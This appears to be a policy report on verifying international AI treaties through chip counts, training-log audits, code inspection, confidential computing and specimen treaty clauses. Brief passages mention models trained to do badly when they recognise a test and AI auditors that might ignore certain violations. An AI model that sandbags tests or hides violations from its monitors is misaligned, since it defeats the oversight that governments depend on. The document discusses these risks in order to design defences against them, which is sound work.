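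Britain and the United States could clear each other's inspectors for a classified AI program if their leaders wanted to. Each can already confirm its own citizens' clearances, and they have shared even nuclear weapons secrets since 1958. Dependence is also less of a problem because neither country needs to take over the other's vetting. But each would still want to protect its companies, and the dispute over the AI Security Institute shows that access can depend on an administration's priorities. A written agreement on what inspectors may see would therefore matter more than another background check.

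The United States and China have no comparable agreement, and neither can properly investigate the other's citizens. A special clearance for Chinese inspectors would give Washington information about them and power over them, but little confidence that they wouldn't share what they learned with Beijing. The same would be true of a Chinese clearance for American inspectors. Uncleared inspectors could instead check hardware and agreed records, while each side's own experts examined the classified material under foreign observation. But neither country should treat the other's certificate as strong evidence of compliance until it can test the other's experts in ways they can't easily recognise as tests.

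That would leave rivals unable to verify some rules with much confidence, including a ban on particular research methods inside a military laboratory. A treaty-body inspector from a third country might do somewhat better, especially if a joint panel had approved her and she reported to an organisation both sides trusted. But she would still know the secret when she went home, so the two governments would have to decide whether confirming compliance was worth that risk.

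## How would each rule work in an inspection of an AI program?

The rules for visiting missile bases and chemical plants would suit an inspection that counts AI chips. They would work less well for checking the records of a training run. They would protect little if inspectors had to read secret training code, because inspectors can't judge the code without understanding it.

### Three tasks

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inspections of data centres from inspections of AI developers, which could include interviews, audits of training records and reviews of code. Inspecting training records and inspecting models expose different secrets, so it makes sense to treat them as separate tasks.

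Counting chips needs the least access. Inspectors have to see the racks, the chips' serial numbers and the cables between them. They may also notice how guards protect the site, how much power it can draw and, at a military base, equipment unrelated to AI. The cables matter if a treaty lets a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests linking chips closely in groups of, for example, 128, and giving each group only a slow connection to the outside. A group could still send out text, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing any code.

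Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for, so inspectors may also need the records of training runs. In "compute accounting", the operator lists every job and shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden one. Suppose 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and the log accounts for 7 million. If the smallest forbidden training run takes 1 million chip-hours, the missing 200,000 are too few for one, though five such months would be enough. Inspectors also have to check that the log is accurate, for example by re-running some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The same records can reveal the training data, the settings and the failed experiments, which a rival could then avoid repeating.

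Examining a model or its code exposes the most secrets. Inspectors might test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or read the code to see whether a developer used a forbidden method. Testing brings them close to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The code contains algorithmic secrets, unpublished ideas about how to build or train AI.

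Inspectors have secrets to protect too, because a developer who learns the test questions can train a model to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, therefore calls for test environments that the company can't watch or influence. A government would be reluctant to let foreigners run hidden tests on its most valuable model.

### Objections and nationality

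Counting chips takes training but no rare talent, so the treaty body could train replacements if a state refused a dozen inspectors. New START's short list of grounds for refusal would also be tolerable for chip counts.

Experts who can audit training code are much harder to replace. Suppose 300 AI experts are willing to serve, but 180 of them are citizens of the two rivals. The treaty excludes both nationalities, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. If one in five of the remaining 120 can audit training code, the treaty body has 24 code auditors. It wants a team of six for each rival and a reserve for every member, which takes all 24. If the rivals reject a third of the auditors, the remaining 16 are enough for both teams but leave only four reserves instead of twelve.

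Refusals do more harm when both rivals reject the same people, because an inspector whom only one rival refuses can still inspect the other. If each refuses a different eight, the treaty body has just enough inspectors to fill both teams and all the reserve places. If both refuse the same eight, perhaps the best-known experts in the field, it is eight inspectors short.

The nationality rule reduces the supply of skilled inspectors more than the objections do. If the rivals' citizens are as skilled as the others, it removes 36 of the 60 people who could audit code. A party-on-party inspection would keep them, but they would report to the rival government. As a compromise, the rivals' citizens could count chips, and only people from other countries would audit the code. Baker and colleagues mention a similar mixture for interviews, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third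 countries to ask the questions.

### Past and future employers

People who can audit training code have usually written some, often for an AI company. An inspector may have worked for a competitor of the laboratory she visits, own shares in a competitor, or hope for a job at a competitor or the laboratory itself.

Many AI experts hold shares in the leading companies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. It would forbid lead auditors to own shares directly in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left an AI company could still help with a narrow technical question. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that banning everyone with past ties to a developer would probably be impractical and undesirable.

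Both proposals concern audits of companies, where disclosure lets readers judge how far to trust a finding. Disclosure does less to protect secrets. An inspector who used to work for OpenAI could still tell her old colleagues what she saw at a laboratory in Shenzhen, even if the laboratory knew about her old job. Rather than rely on disclosure, the treaty body could send her to count chips there and have someone else read the code.

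The jobs inspectors take afterwards may be a bigger danger. Harack and colleagues suggest that people who examine secret material might have to accept a ban of some years on working for any state or leading AI company. Based on pay figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, a senior engineer may earn at least $370,000 a year more than an inspector, so a three-year ban could cost her about $1.1 million. Compensating all 24 code auditors in the example would take about $27 million, a small sum compared with the price of a large data centre. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment for a loss of talent. An AI inspectorate that copied the limit would regularly send experienced people back to the job market.

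Disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts of interest, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. AI experts disagree strongly about how dangerous the technology is, and an inspector with firm views might report violations that did not happen or miss ones that did. A treaty should still not let a state exclude inspectors for their opinions, because nearly every expert has some.

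### Team size and length of stay

New START's limit of ten people would be enough for a chip count. Working in five pairs and spending ten minutes on each chip, the team would check 300 randomly chosen chips in ten hours.

Reviewing code takes longer, and the developer may change it after the inspectors leave. Resident inspectors could keep up with the changes. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

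Resident inspectors posted at the gate of a data centre could watch for chips leaving and learn almost nothing about the research inside. A state has far more reason to refuse them access to the code, where they would see each new idea as it was added.

A larger team also poses more risk to the inspected state when the secret is an idea. Doubling the team made little difference in the American field test of 1967, but one person is enough to leak an algorithmic secret, so each extra reader adds to the risk. At its most demanding level, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for several independently chosen teams, so that one careless or corrupt team can't spoil the result. That is sensible for chips, but for code a second team would double the number of foreigners who know the secret.

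### Escorts who can read code

An escort in a data centre can see whether an inspector touches the wrong rack. When the inspector searches on a computer, the escort must understand the queries to distinguish a search for the largest training jobs, which tests compliance, from a search for the most successful ones, which finds research worth stealing.

ProPublica found that Microsoft's "digital escorts" often lacked the skill to police the engineers they worked with. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's computer systems. Because the engineers could not have direct access to sensitive systems, Microsoft hired escorts in the United States with security clearances to enter the commands for them. An engineer might briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the commands into the government's system. In September 2025,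 after nearly a decade of this arrangement, the Pentagon banned vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

The escorts' clearances did not help them understand the commands. An AI treaty would need at least one escort who could, probably an engineer from the inspected laboratory, and another to watch the room. The inspectors would ask for each search and the engineer would run it. The engineer could falsify the results, so both sides should keep a log of every request and answer, and the inspectors should repeat some searches on a separate copy of the records. Research would also suffer while a good engineer was away, so a laboratory might be tempted to send a slow one. A deadline for each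 search would limit the delay.

### AI assistants as equipment

Simple tools would be enough to count chips. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter as one way to identify them. Inspectors would photograph the random pattern of glitter on each chip and check it against the photograph on the next visit, when a swapped chip would not match. The inspected state could take the photographs itself and frame them tightly, as under New START.

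Checking the inside of a chip is harder. At the highest level of auditing, *Frontier AI Auditing* would have auditors destroy some hardware to look for tampering. This raises the same dispute as testing a chemical sample, because neither side will want to rely on the other's laboratory. The inspected state also loses the chip, and the company that designed it may lose a trade secret.

Inspectors would also want AI assistants, since nobody can read millions of lines of code and logs in a few days. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor's memory, unlike a person's, can be wiped afterwards. In 2025 they were unsure when an AI auditor would be capable and reliable enough. Models have improved greatly since then, and the harder problem now is finding one that both sides trust.

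Past equipment rules are poorly suited to an AI assistant. Under New START's rule on unrelated functions, the inspected side could impound any general-purpose AI model. The chemical convention's system of advance approval would work better. Officials could confirm that the copy in front of them was the approved one by checking that the two files matched exactly. But approving a model is much harder than approving a neutron detector, which a specialist can take apart to see how it works. No one can yet rule out that a large model has learned to ignore a particular kind of violation.

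New START guarded against rigged detectors by letting inspectors choose among several sets, but this would not work for an AI assistant because every copy of a model is identical. Instead, each rival state could supply its own assistant. Both assistants would examine the same code, and inspectors would check for themselves wherever either reported a violation. If the inspected state's assistant did not report a problem, the other might still find it. Both would run on a computer that stayed on site with no network connection, and inspectors would seal it between sessions.

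Approval would also have to be quick. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical convention's inspection rules have largely stayed the same since 1997, while AI changes on cycles of six to 24 months. If every new version of the inspectors' assistant needed approval from a conference of all the parties, it could be years behind the laboratory's own models.

### What fits in ten pages of notes

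AI companies have already given outsiders access under strict rules on notes and electronics. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to show its training data to representatives of authors who were suing it. According to Futurism, it had never let an outside party see the data before. The representatives had to use a locked-down computer with no internet access, in a secure room in San Francisco, and could not bring in their own electronics. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) describes similar arrangements in other lawsuits, where reviewers may usually take notes and request printouts but not copy the data directly. A reviewer who breaks such rules has to answer to a judge, but a rival government's inspector would not.

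Rules like these can protect model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Ten pages of notes hold about 20 kilobytes, so an inspector would need 50 million such sets of notes (10¹² ÷ 20,000) to carry the weights out on paper. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold all the weights, so searching inspectors for electronics matters far more than checking their notebooks. An open network connection is also dangerous, but limiting its speed would slow a theft. At one megabyte per second, copying out the weights would take more than eleven days.

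The same rules do very little to protect an algorithmic secret. In 2022 DeepMind published its finding that developers had been making language models too large for their computing budgets and training them on too little text. If DeepMind had kept this secret, a visitor could have written it down in one sentence of about a hundred characters, a two-hundredth of what fits in ten pages of notes, or left with it memorized.

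A treaty can restrict what an inspector sends out during her visit. Harack and colleagues propose that people who examine secret material work in a controlled facility and transmit only one bit, a yes or a no, for each judgement. They suggest that even a flag visible from far outside the facility might be enough to send the answer. At eight bits a character, an inspector would need about 800 answers to leak a hundred-character secret, and a treaty could limit her to twenty.

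An inspector eventually goes home, and she could take secrets with her. The most extreme precaution Harack and colleagues consider is for her to live and work in isolation for years, which they think is unworkable in most cases. They also suggest giving inspectors their most sensitive work early in their service, so that they can do less sensitive work while travel restrictions last. Delaying a leak by even a year or two would help, because rivals may discover the same idea themselves in the meantime.

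### Evidence that the inspected side could alter

Two governments can divide a chemical sample and each keep part of it. A computer log is easier to falsify than a divided sample, because whoever controls the computer may be able to change an entry without leaving a trace.

Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic commitment, which lets inspectors detect later changes to the laboratory's logs. The laboratory runs each hour's log through a formula that produces a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, and gives only the fingerprint to the treaty body. Nobody can reconstruct the log from it, but changing even one character of the log would produce a different fingerprint. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so a 30-day month of hourly fingerprints takes up 23 kilobytes. Inspectors later choose, for example, twenty hours at random, and the laboratory has to produce logs that match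 the fingerprints for those hours. If it had rewritten the logs for one hour in ten, the inspectors would have an 88 percent chance of choosing at least one of the altered logs.

Fingerprints can't show that the original log was true. A laboratory that writes false entries from the start will pass the fingerprint check, so inspectors also need to re-run some of the jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a data centre that both sides trust to do this "a tall order".

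Researchers are looking for stronger proofs. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a chain of records that a developer can add to but not rewrite, which outsiders could use to check whether particular data went into a model. But in both situations the paper considers, the outsider has the finished model, and in one the outsider also has the training data. The method therefore suits an open developer better than a secret program.

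A zero-knowledge proof would reveal nothing except that a statement is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such proofs are much harder for training than for running a finished model. Training is orders of magnitude more complex and takes a long time, much of it is random, and each step depends on the ones before.

The laboratory could also show inspectors a weak model, or train a model to do badly whenever it recognises a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit can be right about a company's main product and still miss a riskier internal system. If the laboratory fingerprinted the weights during training, inspectors could confirm they were testing the same model. Fingerprinting wouldn't reveal a model the laboratory had never declared.

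### What can the report reveal?

New START's jointly signed reports would be a good model for a chip count. A report on code is harder to write, because describing the violation may reveal the secret. A government could learn to use a forbidden training method from a report that explains it, though it would learn little from being told only that its rival had used one. The details could stay under seal at the laboratory, as sensitive design information does under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors could report only their finding. The other government would then have to decide whether to accuse its rival of cheating based on evidence it hadn't seen.

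Inspectors also need a way to report that they couldn't reach a conclusion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends accepting insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. OPCW inspectors do much the same when they record an "uncertainty". *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and would have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That rule would be hard to apply to a military laboratory, because its justification for refusing access may itself be secret.

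*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would give evaluators full editorial control of their findings. This fits the OPCW's practice better than New START's.

### Where could a device replace a person?

An information barrier works best when negotiators can write down the question in advance. For example, a sealed meter could check whether the connection between two groups of chips was slower than the agreed limit. It could do this every second without anyone visiting.

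*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more ambitious device, a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and erase its secrets if anyone broke into its enclosure. It could record how much computation a job used and help show that certain operations were not performed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such records might reveal whether a developer used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. But checking this without exposing private details was still an open problem.

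To test a model, the two sides could use confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips. The inspected state's model and the inspectors' questions go into a protected part of the chip, where neither side can read the other's data. Both sides approve the code beforehand, and only the agreed result comes out. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of this kind, though only on small systems that were not in production.

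*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state, and an inspected state would have the chips in its own building. Harack and colleagues suggest putting their jointly checked data centre in a neutral country, but the inspected state would then have to send its model abroad.

Besides checking the devices, people would still have to interview staff and investigate strange readings, because a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. Baker and colleagues describe an intermediate option in which human auditors receive limited information beyond a yes or no, such as which part of a declaration needs another look. For now, a person would also have to judge any unfamiliar training method.

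In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described "treaty-grade" checks of an AI company as infeasible, though perhaps possible by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Even then, according to the paper, the checks would probably need government involvement and perhaps auditors with security clearances.

### Specimen clauses

These clauses assume that a treaty body employs the inspectors. The nationality and report clauses would not work if the parties inspected each other. Chip inspectors would see only data-centre hardware, while code inspectors could also see training records, models and code. The numbers in the clauses are only examples.

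Negotiators could start with the chip inspectors and add the rest later. The IAEA did not have INFCIRC/153 until about thirteen years after its founding, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out, though negotiators may not have that much time with AI.

| Rule | Specimen clause | Treaty model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | A state may refuse a chip inspector only for an indictment, a conviction, an expulsion, a breach of inspection rules or recent work for a competitor. Before designation, it may refuse up to a third of the code inspectors in each specialty without giving a reason. | New START for chip inspectors; START I's rule on monitors for code inspectors | Both rivals may refuse the same few experts |
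| Nationality | Citizens of the two rivals may count chips but may not inspect code. | The chemical convention's rule for challenge inspections | It excludes many of the people with the right skills |
| Employment | Code inspectors disclose past employers and sell their shares in AI companies. For three years after leaving, they may not work for an AI company or a government, and the treaty body compensates them. | The OPCW's secrecy agreement, which lasts five years after employment | Informal advice to a company is hard to detect |
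| Team size | Up to ten chip inspectors may stay for 24 hours. Up to six code inspectors may stay until they finish. | New START; the chemical convention's unlimited time at the most dangerous plants | Each code inspector is another possible leak |
| Escorts | An escort who understands code runs each search within an hour of the request, and both sides keep a log. | New START's escorts and jointly signed measurements | The escort can falsify a result |
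| Equipment | Each rival supplies one AI assistant, which the other may test for 30 days. Both assistants run on a sealed computer without a network connection, and the two sides wipe it together afterwards. | New START's procedure for radiation detectors | Tests may not expose a hidden flaw |
| Notes | Inspectors bring no electronics of their own and write on numbered pages. The inspected state may copy every page except one a day, which inspectors may seal for plans and suspicions. | The chemical convention's right to copies; New START's ban on personal devices at the site | A valuable idea fits on the sealed page or in memory |
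| Records | The laboratory sends the treaty body a fingerprint of its logs every hour. Inspectors choose which hours to check and which jobs to re-run. | The IAEA's audits of nuclear records | The original log may be false |
| Report | Inspectors report compliance, a violation or insufficient evidence. The details stay at the laboratory under the treaty body's seal. | The OPCW's "uncertainty"; the IAEA's sealed design information | Governments may not act on evidence they can't see |
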